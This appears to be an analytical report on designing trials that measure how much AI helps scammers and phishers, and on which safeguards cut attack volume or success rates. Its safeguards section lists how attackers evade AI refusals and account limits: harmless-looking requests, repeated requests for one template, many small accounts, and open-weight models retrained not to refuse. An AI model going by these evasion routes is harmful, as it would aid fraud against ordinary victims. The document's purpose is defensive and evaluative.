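Yu and colleagues counted the weaknesses testers found and separately graded their severity, which helps to distinguish more successes from more harm per success. But they didn't count failed attempts on the machines the testers were allowed to attack, so their results can't show whether AI users made more attempts or succeeded in a larger share of them.

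A scam trial should randomize novices and experts separately, because AI may help one group much more than the other. Researchers should test everyone's skill at writing scams and at using AI before assigning them to groups. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, because they wouldn't know how to use it. A practice session would help, as long as the group without AI gets equal practice with its own tools.

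Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard because search engines now include AI answers and anyone can open a chatbot on their phone. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate would be 6%, and AI would appear to raise success by only two thirds. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

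Excluding participants who cheated could introduce a new bias, since they may differ from the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a main analysis that keeps everyone in their assigned group, and a second that adjusts for what people actually used.

The AI can change during a study too. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update. Researchers should use a fixed version or, if they can't, spread both groups evenly over the study period. Yu and colleagues fixed the version of their AI coding tool and chose a model that seldom interrupted authorized work. Their study therefore measures how much a cooperative model helps, which may be more than an attacker would get from one that often refuses.

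They also ran the AI once without a human, and it failed to break into any of the internal machines. A scam trial should also include an AI-only group, because some scammers will automate everything. That group would need many runs to give a reliable result.

### Three ways to set the effort

For the fixed-effort comparison, researchers can randomly assign attackers a limit of one, five or 30 minutes per message and compare success rates with and without AI at each limit. For the fixed-quality comparison, they can use the same data to compare how long each group needs to reach the same success rate. If attackers with AI reach a 10% success rate in one minute and attackers without it are still below 10% after 30 minutes, the researchers should report a time reduction of "more than 30-fold" rather than guess an exact figure.

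A study should not multiply the results of the two comparisons, because they describe the same improvement in different ways. In the invented phishing example used earlier, AI raised the success rate tenfold at one minute per message and cut the time per message 30-fold at a 10% success rate. Multiplying these would suggest a 300-fold gain, but a writer who spends a minute on each message gets 0.6 successes an hour without AI and six with it, a tenfold gain.

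The trial needs another arm in which attackers decide how many messages to send and how much work to put into each. Every attacker gets the same budget, perhaps four hours and $20. Some may use AI to send far more messages, and others to improve a few. Researchers can then use log shares to divide the increase in successes between scale and quality.

In all of these arms, researchers should assign targets at random from one pool. Attackers in the free-choice arm decide how many people to contact, but not which ones. If they chose their own targets, a change in targets could look like a change in quality. To measure how AI changes the choice of targets, researchers can add a separate arm in which attackers pick their own.

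Every attacker should also have access to the same information about the targets. Coworkers may warn each other about a suspicious message, so it helps to send all the messages within a short period or to choose targets who don't know each other.

### From delivery to the final outcome

The trial should record what happens at each stage, because AI might help at one and not at the next. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) did this with simulated phishing emails sent to about 9,000 university employees. Of the people sent human-written emails, 50.7% opened them, 10.9% clicked and 4.8% entered data on the fake page. More than half of those who clicked then held back from entering data, which a study that stopped at clicks would miss.

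Their records begin after delivery, because the university let the emails bypass its filters. A scam trial could fill this gap by also sending each message to test accounts with ordinary spam filters.

The human writer and GPT-4 worked from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it also removes any advantage that the AI or the human might have in choosing what to write about. With only one human writer, the results may also depend heavily on that person's talent.

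A study of a long scam should include people who stop replying in its results. Gressel and colleagues enrolled 32 people in their week-long WhatsApp experiment, but 10 withdrew, and the published success rates cover only the other 22. Counting those 10 as failures lowers the AI's success rate from 46% to 31% and the human's from 18% to 13%. The ratio between the rates hardly changes, because each participant was talking to both the AI and the human. In a trial where each participant talks to only one of them, a difference in dropout between the two groups could change the ratio a lot.

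Biology studies give another reason to measure the final outcome. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares earlier trials. In one, 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. In another, 153 novices worked in a laboratory, and AI had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. The trials used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but success on computer-based tasks may not carry over to laboratory work.

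A study should also record labor and computing costs separately. Heiding and colleagues took about a minute to check each AI email, even when they changed nothing. At $20 an hour, that minute costs 33 cents, compared with four cents for the AI. Researchers should log the minutes people spend working, excluding breaks.

A study should report set-up costs separately from running costs, because set-up costs matter less as a campaign grows. Suppose an AI tool costs $1,000 to build and five cents per message to run, while a human-written message costs $1. In a campaign of 1,000 messages, each AI message costs $1.05, slightly more than a human-written one. In a campaign of 100,000, each AI message costs six cents, about one-seventeenth of the human cost.

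### How many people does the trial need?

The number of targets depends on the success rates that the researchers want to tell apart:

> people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents.

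| Success rates to tell apart | People per group at 5% | People per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 54% and 64% | About 380 | About 640 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 | About 13,100 |

An increase from 1% to 1.5% is larger in relative terms than one from 54% to 64%, but it takes about 20 times as many people to detect. With 7,700 people in each group, only about 77 people in one group and 116 in the other would fall for the scam, and chance can easily shift such small numbers.

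The first row uses the 54% click rate for the expert's email in the 2024 phishing experiment. Heiding and colleagues planned that experiment to detect only large effects. With about 25 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the click rate for the AI's email was nearly 90%.

To show that AI is as good as an expert, researchers must decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie, then rule out any larger gap. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If the true click rate were 54% for both, a study would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 10 percentage points or more in either direction.

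A trial must be larger still to show that AI helps novices more than experts. According to the trial guidelines, testing for such a difference takes an estimated four times the sample needed to test whether AI helps at all, if the difference between the two groups' gains is as large as the average gain. In the 54% and 64% example, the trial would need about 3,000 targets in total instead of 760.

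These calculations treat every target as independent, but people who get messages from the same gifted writer will all be more likely to fall for them. Suppose 5% of the variation in responses comes from differences between writers. To detect 54% against 64%, each group would then need:

| Targets per attacker | Targets per group | Attackers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 460 | 92 |
| 20 | 740 | 37 |
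| 100 | 2,260 | 23 |

Measuring the quality effect requires many targets, because each one provides only a yes-or-no result, but it also requires more than a few attackers. The median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people, which would be a reasonable number of attackers for a scam trial but far too few targets.

Adding targets does not help a study measure how long attackers take to write a message. That requires more attackers or more writing tasks. Suppose about two thirds of attackers take between half and twice the typical time. A trial would then need about 16 attackers per group to detect that AI halves the time, and about 155 to detect a 20% saving. If half of the variation comes from the task and not the person, giving each attacker eight tasks cuts the 155 to about 87. More tasks could not bring it below about 77, because some people write faster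 than others.

Some researchers reject this approach. The protocol in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) favors detailed description over statistical power because the goal is to understand how AI changes what people do, not to get a single yes-or-no answer. A small study with screen recordings and interviews can show how scammers might use AI, but it can't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 1.5% one, which is a difference of 5,000 victims for a gang that contacts a million people. It seems best to do both kinds of study, and to report a range for the size of the effect instead of a yes-or-no answer.

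### From counts to shares

Suppose 50 novices with AI and 50 without took part in the free-choice arm, each with four hours. The researchers also ran a group of 50 experts without AI and sent a standard template to as many people as the AI users contacted. These are the invented results:

| Group | Messages | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI | 5,000 | 16% | 800 |
| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
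| Experts without AI | 500 | 24% | 120 |
| Template | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |

Each success rate is the group's total successes divided by its total messages. Averaging the individual attackers' success rates would give someone who sent five messages as much weight as someone who sent 200, and multiplying that average by the total number of messages would not give the number of successes.

The researchers can then compare the novices with AI to each baseline:

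| Baseline | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Log shares, scale and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | ×5 | ×1.6 | ×8 | 77% and 23% |
| Experts without AI | ×10 | ×0.67 | ×6.7 | 121% and −21% |
| Template | ×1 | ×4 | ×4 | 0% and 100% |

The report should include all of these results because they apply to different attackers. The template comparison has no scale effect only because the researchers set the number of messages, so its result applies to a scammer with a fixed list of targets.

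Each multiplier also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is to draw 50 attackers at random from each group, allowing repeats, recalculate everything, and repeat this thousands of times. Drawing whole attackers instead of single messages accounts for differences between writers. If the 95% intervals against novices without AI were 4 to 6.25 for attempts and 1.23 to 2.08 for the success rate, scale's share would run from about 67% to 87%. This range assumes that errors in the two multipliers are unrelated, which redrawing the attackers would check. If AI barely changes the total, the shares can vary widely, and it is better to report only the multipliers.

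The researchers should publish this plan, including which baseline and outcome matter most, before they collect any data. Otherwise they could choose the comparison that gives the most striking result.

### What happens outside the trial

A trial fixes the number of attackers, so it can't measure how many more AI attracts. Expert estimates are a poor substitute, given how much the experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed about such numbers.

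The trial also covers only the kind of attack the researchers chose. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, makes this point about a laboratory trial in biology, which tested only whether novices could use AI to do practical work they could not do without it. Likewise, a trial of phishing emails gives little evidence about fake shops.

To study new attackers, researchers have to look for changes in AI use in the real world. They can, for example, find the date when an operation adopted AI, as Wack and colleagues did for DC Weekly. Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's full archive before anyone publicly exposed the operation, and checked the articles' ID numbers for gaps that would suggest deletions. Other things may have changed when the site adopted AI, so a comparison with similar sites that didn't adopt it would help. DC Weekly's output rose 2.4-fold, but if output at comparable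 sites had risen 1.2-fold over the same period, only a doubling could be attributed to AI.

Researchers can also use the release date of a new model. A release affects almost everyone at once, so they can compare scams in languages where the new model writes much better than older ones with scams in languages that older models already handled well. If the number of first-time senders jumps only in the languages where the writing improved, AI probably brought those senders in. But a new account may belong to an existing gang, so researchers would need to link accounts through payment details, websites or reused text.

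One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees points out that companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company gave some countries access a few months before others for technical reasons, the staggered release would create something close to an experiment at little extra cost.

Account bans let a study measure what changes when a gang loses access to an AI model. After an AI company bans a gang, a messaging platform could check whether the gang sends fewer messages, gets fewer replies per message, or both. A drop in messages would suggest that AI mainly provided scale, and a drop in replies per message would suggest that it mainly provided quality. Gangs may switch to another model within days, though, so a small drop is weak evidence that AI mattered little. Companies also tend to ban the most visible gangs first, so the fairest comparison is with similar gangs banned a few weeks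 later.

Platforms and email providers are useful partners because they can count the attempts that crime records miss. But the success rate still depends on what counts as an attempt. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, security systems detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, and another 934 got through and led to incidents. The researchers put the attackers' success rate at around 5%. However, the university's mail system blocked 752,087 phishing emails in 90 days, or about 500,000 per 60 days, which would make the success rate about 0.2%. The larger count probably includes many copies of the same email.

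A trial usually sends each person one message, so it also can't measure saturation, the point at which extra messages stop producing extra victims. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning some workplaces to get one simulated phishing email a month and others to get ten. Suppose people click on 10% of the emails when they get one a month, but only 3% when they get ten. Ten times as many emails then produce three times as many clicks, whereas a calculation that assumed a constant success rate would predict ten times as many. Real saturation also involves competition between gangs, which researchers can measure only with platform data.

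Defenders adapt as well. To measure this, researchers can repeat the trial every few months with new targets, using both the original messages and newly written ones. If the old messages stop working but the new ones still work, attackers are keeping up with defenders. Without the old messages, the researchers would see a steady success rate and might conclude that nothing had changed.

### Deceiving people without harming them

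People who know that a message is fake may react differently from people who don't, so a realistic trial usually has to deceive its targets. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that a study's value must justify the deception, and that deception is unacceptable if it significantly harms bystanders. On this view, too small a sample is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one, because the researchers deceive people and learn little. Bystanders can include help desk staff. At Bethany and colleagues' university, nobody tells the help desk when a phishing exercise will take place, so its staff have to deal with a surge of reports.

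Studies have handled consent in very different ways:

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | The messages were simulated and stayed inside a survey | Nothing hidden to reveal |
| *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) | They had agreed to take part in studies that might involve deception | Full explanation, including for people who dropped out |
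| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) | Their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing | Full explanation, with 60 days to withdraw |
| *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) | Their employer sometimes sent simulated phishing | No explanation of the study, though some learned at once that they had clicked on a fake |

Recruiting people who have agreed in advance to possible deception seems the best compromise for most scam trials. They may be a little more suspicious than the public, but that would lower success rates both with and without AI, so the ratio between the two should be distorted less than the rates themselves. *Phishing in Organizations* is the hardest to defend, because nobody had a chance to withdraw their data.

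A good debriefing is prompt and specific. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment at a government ministry, employees were debriefed the day after the last phishing email. The debriefing explained the study's purpose and design, how the researchers had protected employees' privacy, and where to send questions. It also said that nobody would face consequences for filling in personal details. By contrast, employees who entered data in Bethany and colleagues' experiment had two weeks to complete extra training, and the university normally emails the manager of anyone who doesn't finish. Research participants shouldn't get into trouble for being fooled, though this approach may be reasonable for a workplace exercise. If a trial spreads false political claims, the debriefing should also correct them.

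Participants need more protection in a long conversation than when they receive a single email, because they can become attached to the person they think they are talking to. An ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to hide that one partner was an AI, provided participants learned the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted. The researchers screened out people in severe distress and banned links, photos and contact outside the chat. Software scanned for worrying keywords, staff read the conversations twice a day, and the study had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone for help. The researchers reported no harm to participants.

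The final outcome should be a harmless stand-in for the real loss. A fake login page can record that someone typed a password without storing the password, and a scammer can ask the target to install a safe app instead of making an investment. The request must be the same with and without AI, which it wasn't in the WhatsApp experiment. To get closer to theft, researchers could give participants a $20 bonus, see whether the attacker talks them into sending it away, and refund it afterwards. People are probably more careless with a bonus than with their savings, so even this can't measure harm per success, which has to come from records of real losses.

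### What to report

A clear result should fit into one sentence. The trial guidelines offer a template, and a scam study could fill it in like this: "Among novice writers, four hours' access to this model raised successes from 2 to 16 per person, compared with web search alone, in a trial during March 2027." Behind that sentence, every uplift study should report:

1. the attackers' skill and experience with AI, and the tools they had without it
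2. the exact AI model, its version, and how often it refused
3. what counts as an attempt and as a success
4. how the researchers chose the targets and assigned them to groups
5. the number of people who reached each stage, from delivery to the final outcome
6. human minutes, computing costs and set-up costs for each group
7. the multiplier for attempts and for the success rate, each with its interval, and the log shares under each baseline
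8. the smallest difference the study could reliably detect
9. dropouts, cheating, and any departures from the published plan
10. which of new attackers, saturation, adapting defenders and harm per success the study didn't measure

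## Which safeguards reduce scale, and which reduce quality?

We can sort safeguards by which term of the harm formula they lower. Limits on sending messages reduce the number of attempts, and anything that makes people harder to fool reduces the success rate. Other safeguards act after a scammer has deceived someone, when the scammer is trying to get into an account or collect money.

| Safeguard | What it mainly lowers | How attackers get round it |
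|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and usage limits for AI accounts | Attempts and attackers | Resellers, or models they run themselves |
| Detection of bulk use | Attempts | Many small accounts |
| Sender authentication | Attempts | New domains with similar names |
| Fees or limits on mass messaging | Attempts | Hijacked accounts |
| Takedown of domains and account networks | Attempts | New domains and accounts |
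| Refusals by AI models | Success rate | Requests that look harmless |
| Limits on impersonation | Success rate | Invented people and companies |
| Warnings and staff training | Success rate | Better pretexts |
| Confirming requests through a second channel | Success rate | Persuading the victim to keep it secret |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Losses after the deception | Persuading the victim to make the payment |
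| Payment delays | Losses after the deception | Waiting, or splitting the payment |
| Bank reimbursement rules | Losses after the deception | Payments that the rules don't cover |

Several of these safeguards could fit in more than one category. With sender authentication, for example, the receiving mail server checks that an email came from the domain in its sender address. This stops many forged emails from arriving, and it keeps criminals from using a bank's real address, so the emails that do arrive are less convincing.

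Sending fees work only against attacks that earn very little per message. The Storm botnet's pharmacy emails brought in about $8 of sales per million, so a fee of a thousandth of a cent per email would have come to more than the sales. If 3% of recipients pay $500 each, a message earns $15 on average, and no plausible fee would stop the scammer.

### 30 successes or 100?

In the first section's example, scammers using AI went from sending 1,000 messages at a 2% success rate to sending 5,000 at 3%. A safeguard that cuts the messages back to 1,000 leaves 30 of the 150 successes, and one that cuts the success rate back to 2% leaves 100. Reducing scale therefore prevents more successes in this example, but reducing quality prevents more in other attacks.

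| Attack | No safeguard | Messages cut to 1,000 | Success rate cut to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 messages at 3% | 150 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,500 messages at 10% | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| 5,000 messages at 3%, and scammers replace three quarters of any they lose | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| One message to one valuable target | 3% chance | 3% chance | 2% chance |

The message limit does better in the first row only because it removes 80% of the messages, while the other safeguard removes a third of the success rate. Halving either the number of messages or the success rate would leave 75 successes. The split between scale and quality therefore shows how much a safeguard could achieve by undoing AI's effect on one factor, but a safeguard can do more than that. For example, a good enough login system could reduce the success rate far below the 2% that scammers managed without AI.

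A message limit may also prevent fewer successes than the table shows, because scammers choose whom to drop. If they can identify the 1,000 people most likely to pay, and 6% of them do, 60 successes remain.

How many of their lost messages the scammers can replace matters even more. In this example, if they replace more than 58%, cutting the success rate is the better choice. They could also make up for a lower success rate by sending more messages, but at 2% they would need 7,500 messages to get back to 150 successes, and they would have to find 2,500 more people to send them to.

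Volume limits are useless against a spy who wants a file that only one engineer can open. If any password at a company with 5,000 employees would do, both safeguards fail, because the spy is almost certain to fool someone with either 1,000 messages at a 3% success rate or 5,000 at 2%. Assuming employees respond independently, the success rate would have to fall to about 0.014% to reduce the spy's chance to 50% with 5,000 messages.

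### What AI companies can limit

Refusals work best when a request reveals the crime, as a request for a fake message from a named bank does. Romance scams consist mostly of messages like "How was your day?", and a request to translate one of those reveals nothing criminal. Stricter refusals would not help much, because refusing to translate friendly messages would also block legitimate users. Filters that read whole conversations have more evidence to use, but the ones Gressel and colleagues tested detected none of the romance scams.

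Refusals also do little against someone who needs only one usable template and can keep asking for it.

Account limits have the opposite weakness, because they do little to restrict an attacker who needs few requests per attempt. Suppose an AI company allows 1,000 requests per account per day. A template for 5,000 people takes one request, so the limit makes no difference. Personalized emails to the same people take 5,000 requests, or five days on one account. Having the model hold 5,000 conversations of 200 replies each takes a million requests, or 1,000 days. Account limits and bulk detection are therefore most promising against automated conversation, where refusals are weakest. One example is the Chinese dating-app studio, with its 170,000 messages a day. But high volume is only a reason to look more closely, because a legitimate companion app can be just as busy.

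These safeguards depend on the attacker needing an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, as the Braunschweig researchers did. The developer then can't count requests, check identities or ban users. People can also retrain the model not to refuse, and the AI Security Institute found that models altered this way gave much more help with fraud.

Banning scammers from a company's model achieves less if they can switch to an open-weight one. Suppose they make 5,000 attempts, with a 3% success rate using the company's model and 2.8% using an open-weight one. The ban reduces their successes from 150 to 140, whereas without any AI they would have 20. The ban's benefit depends on the gap between the two models and shrinks as open-weight models improve. A ban could still have a large effect on someone who lacks the skill or hardware to run an open-weight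 model, which is one reason to expect account limits to work better against novices than against organized gangs.

Attackers who run their own models still need email accounts, phone numbers, domains and somewhere to receive money. Limits on these apply no matter which model wrote the message.

### How long do takedowns last?

The best study of replacement is about DDoS attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic, rather than AI misuse. Websites called booters rent out these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined two waves of police seizures of booter sites. The first, in December 2022, took 49 domains and shut down half of the booters then operating. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. The number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell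 by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, which is a reduction of about 2% to 5% over a year. A second wave five months later hardly changed the number of attacks.

The returning booter sites did lose 80% to 90% of their visitors. Customers are harder to replace than a domain name, and the same may be true of a propaganda network's followers. If an account with 20,000 subscribers is banned, AI can rewrite its posts in minutes but can't bring back the subscribers. Takedowns might therefore do more lasting damage to influence operations than to phishing, although booters are only an analogy. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that police should aim to keep the booter market unstable, and that it would be a win if only committed criminals still used it.

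Police have also tried to reduce the number of attackers directly. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, this cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. If AI brings many curious novices into fraud, a similar campaign might be good value, since novices probably know the least about the risk of arrest.

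The March 2026 takedown of Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that rented out tools for getting past login codes, had an even shorter effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown* reports that the service accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked by mid-2025, and that authorities and companies seized 330 of its domains. *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that daily volume fell to 25% of its earlier level on March 4 and 5, then recovered fully. The takedown therefore prevented about a day and a half's worth of the service's usual phishing.

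Other companies saw something different. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) describes criminals spreading the service's tools across rival platforms, so counting only attacks under the Tycoon name would exaggerate what the takedown achieved. *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks*, by the login company Okta, reports that Okta detected 11,199 attempts in July 2025 but only 885 in the month before the takedown, and that detections then rose. Volumes swing so much for other reasons that one company's figures from before and after can't show whether the takedown increased or reduced phishing.

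### Training, warnings and second opinions

Staff training is the most common way to try to lower the success rate, but large trials suggest it does very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzes an eight-month randomized trial at a large Californian hospital system, in which 19,789 employees received a simulated phishing email each month. Most of those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, while a control group saw only an error message.

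Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in a statistical model. A 9.5% cut would reduce the 150 successes in the scam example to about 136. Employees who had recently finished their required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a password-reset message, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy, a gap 17 times the size of the training effect. An attacker who finds a better pretext can easily cancel out the benefit of training, and AI lets attackers try many pretexts with little effort.

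One reason for the weak result is that people hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who didn't finish one. They may have been more careful people already, but finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation. Training appeared to do harm in the earlier company trial, *Phishing in Organizations*, where 801 employees in the training group clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training.

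Over the eight months at the hospital, 56% of employees clicked at least one phishing link. No plausible improvement in training would stop an attacker who needs only one employee to click.

Training may still be useful for getting staff to report phishing, an effect Ho and colleagues didn't study. If one person reports a bulk email quickly, the security team can delete every copy, so a few alert employees protect everyone else. Reporting mainly defends against scale. Attackers could weaken it by using AI to word each email differently, because the security team could no longer use one report to find the rest.

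Warnings have a similar timing problem. Moore argues in *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* that most victims see the advice only after they have paid, and that those who see it earlier often accept the scammer's excuse for ignoring it. One American journalist handed over $50,000 in a shoebox less than 12 hours after the first phone call, and the scammer had persuaded her not to tell even her husband.

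Second-channel checks are meant to keep a scammer from isolating the target. An employee who gets an urgent request from the boss calls back on a number the company already had. Fluent writing and voice cloning don't change who answers that number, so the check should work just as well against a better fake. But the employee has to make the call, and a persuasive scammer will try to prevent that. There don't seem to be good trials of how often people follow such a rule under pressure. A company can reduce the problem by setting its payment system to block any large transfer until a second employee approves it.

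### Stopping the loss after the deception

The big advantage of safeguards that act late is that they work without anyone knowing how the scammer succeeded. If banks block 60% of fraudulent payments, the operation that sends 5,000 messages with a 3% success rate and the one that sends 1,500 with a 10% success rate each collect 60 payments instead of 150. An analyst who misjudges the split between scale and quality could choose the wrong safeguard from the earlier table, but that mistake would not change the effect of blocking payments.

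Blocking payments can also reduce attempts, because it makes scams less profitable. In the example with three groups of targets, the scammer contacted 11,100 people at a cost of $0.10 each and had 50 successes. The 10,000 least promising people brought in $0.20 each on average. If banks blocked 60% of payments, those people would bring in only $0.08 each, less than the cost of contacting them. The scammer would then contact only the other 1,100 people, deceive 30 of them and collect from 12. Successful payments would fall from 50 to 12, a 76% drop, although the banks block only 60% of payments.

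Influence operations can change a reader's opinion without a payment or login that a safeguard could block. Safeguards against them therefore have to limit how many people the message reaches or how convincing it is.

### Logins that nobody can give away

Phishing-resistant logins use a security key, which is a small physical device, or a passkey, which does the same job from a phone or computer. Both work only on the website where the user registered them, so even someone who believes a phishing email and opens the fake login page has no password or code to give away.

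Google (2019) worked with two American universities to study a year of attempts to hijack accounts. The figures for text-message codes and phone prompts come from Security Boulevard (2019), and the result for security keys comes from Ausdroid.

| Extra login check | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
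| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Text-message codes let through 4% of bulk attacks but 24% of targeted ones, while security keys had no such gap. If AI lets bulk attackers work like targeted ones, the share of bulk attacks that get past codes could rise towards 24%. Codes are probably weaker today than these figures suggest, because the study is old and services like Tycoon 2FA have since made it routine to pass a victim's code straight to the real website.

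The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes these logins, states that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had fallen for phishing on a work account since the company began requiring security keys in early 2017. The group has an interest in the result, and the claim is several years old. But it is hard to think of another safeguard that could bring the success rate close to the 0.014% needed to protect a company with 5,000 employees. The group also points to similar attacks on the technology companies Twilio and Cloudflare. Only Cloudflare, which used security keys company-wide, prevented a full attack. Ho and colleagues conclude that hospitals would probably get more from hardware keys and password managers than from training.

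According to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 90% of consumers worldwide have heard of passkeys. But many accounts with a passkey still accept a password as a fallback, so a phisher can ask for the password instead.

Strong authentication also can't help when the victim sends the money. OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds* cites evidence that payments with strong authentication suffer less fraud. Yet in Italy, 90% of fraud cases involved payments that users had authorized themselves using strong authentication. The safeguard could still have reduced fraud. For example, if it had cut break-ins from 90 cases to 10 while 90 victims were still tricked into paying, the share of fraud cases involving authorized payments would have risen from 50% to 90%.

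### Payment delays and reimbursement

Moore proposes a defense for these cases. Customers would choose a limit in advance, perhaps $10,000. The bank would delay any larger transfer by 24 hours to 30 days and tell a contact the customer trusts. The customer couldn't switch this off during a scam. A scammer might split the money into smaller transfers, but that takes longer and gives the bank more chances to notice. The proposal could harm people whose trusted contact is an abusive partner, since the delay might stop them from leaving. It would also hold up some legitimate payments, and no one has tested it in a trial.

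Finextra describes British legislation that lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay probably works best against scams that depend on panic. Someone who has trusted an online partner for months may happily wait three days, so delays are weaker against the patient persuasion that AI could let scammers carry out with little effort.

There is better evidence for making banks pay for scam losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives both banks a reason to stop the payment, though it does not take money back from the scammer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that banks responded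 with closer monitoring, payment holds and better detection of accounts that receive stolen money.

In the policy's first year, losses were about 21% (£73 million) lower than in 2023. Scam payments fell 12%, from around 39,600 a month to 34,700, so the average payment must have shrunk by about 10%. On a log scale, fewer payments account for roughly 56% of the fall in losses and smaller payments for 44%, though this split is rough because the evaluation used different reporting periods for values and volumes. The policy may therefore have reduced the harm from each successful scam as well as the number of successful scams. The evaluation can't separate the effect of payment holds from that of the banks' other measures.

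It also can't show how much of the fall the policy caused, because the policy applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that the banks with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. That is consistent with the policy working, but unusually bad figures often improve on their own. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the policy outright.

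UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19% rise in the same kind of fraud in 2025. It counts scams when banks close the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when the payment happens and includes only those reported within a few months. The evaluation therefore misses many romance and investment scams, which victims can take over a year to recognize. AI-run conversation matters most in those scams, so the evaluation's 21% fall is weak evidence about them.

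Some scammers probably also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Banks' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves an estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics considers this estimate conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy. But if scammers avoiding the new rule caused 44% of the £39 million rise in international losses, the low estimate of the net benefit would fall to zero, and at 74% the high estimate would too.
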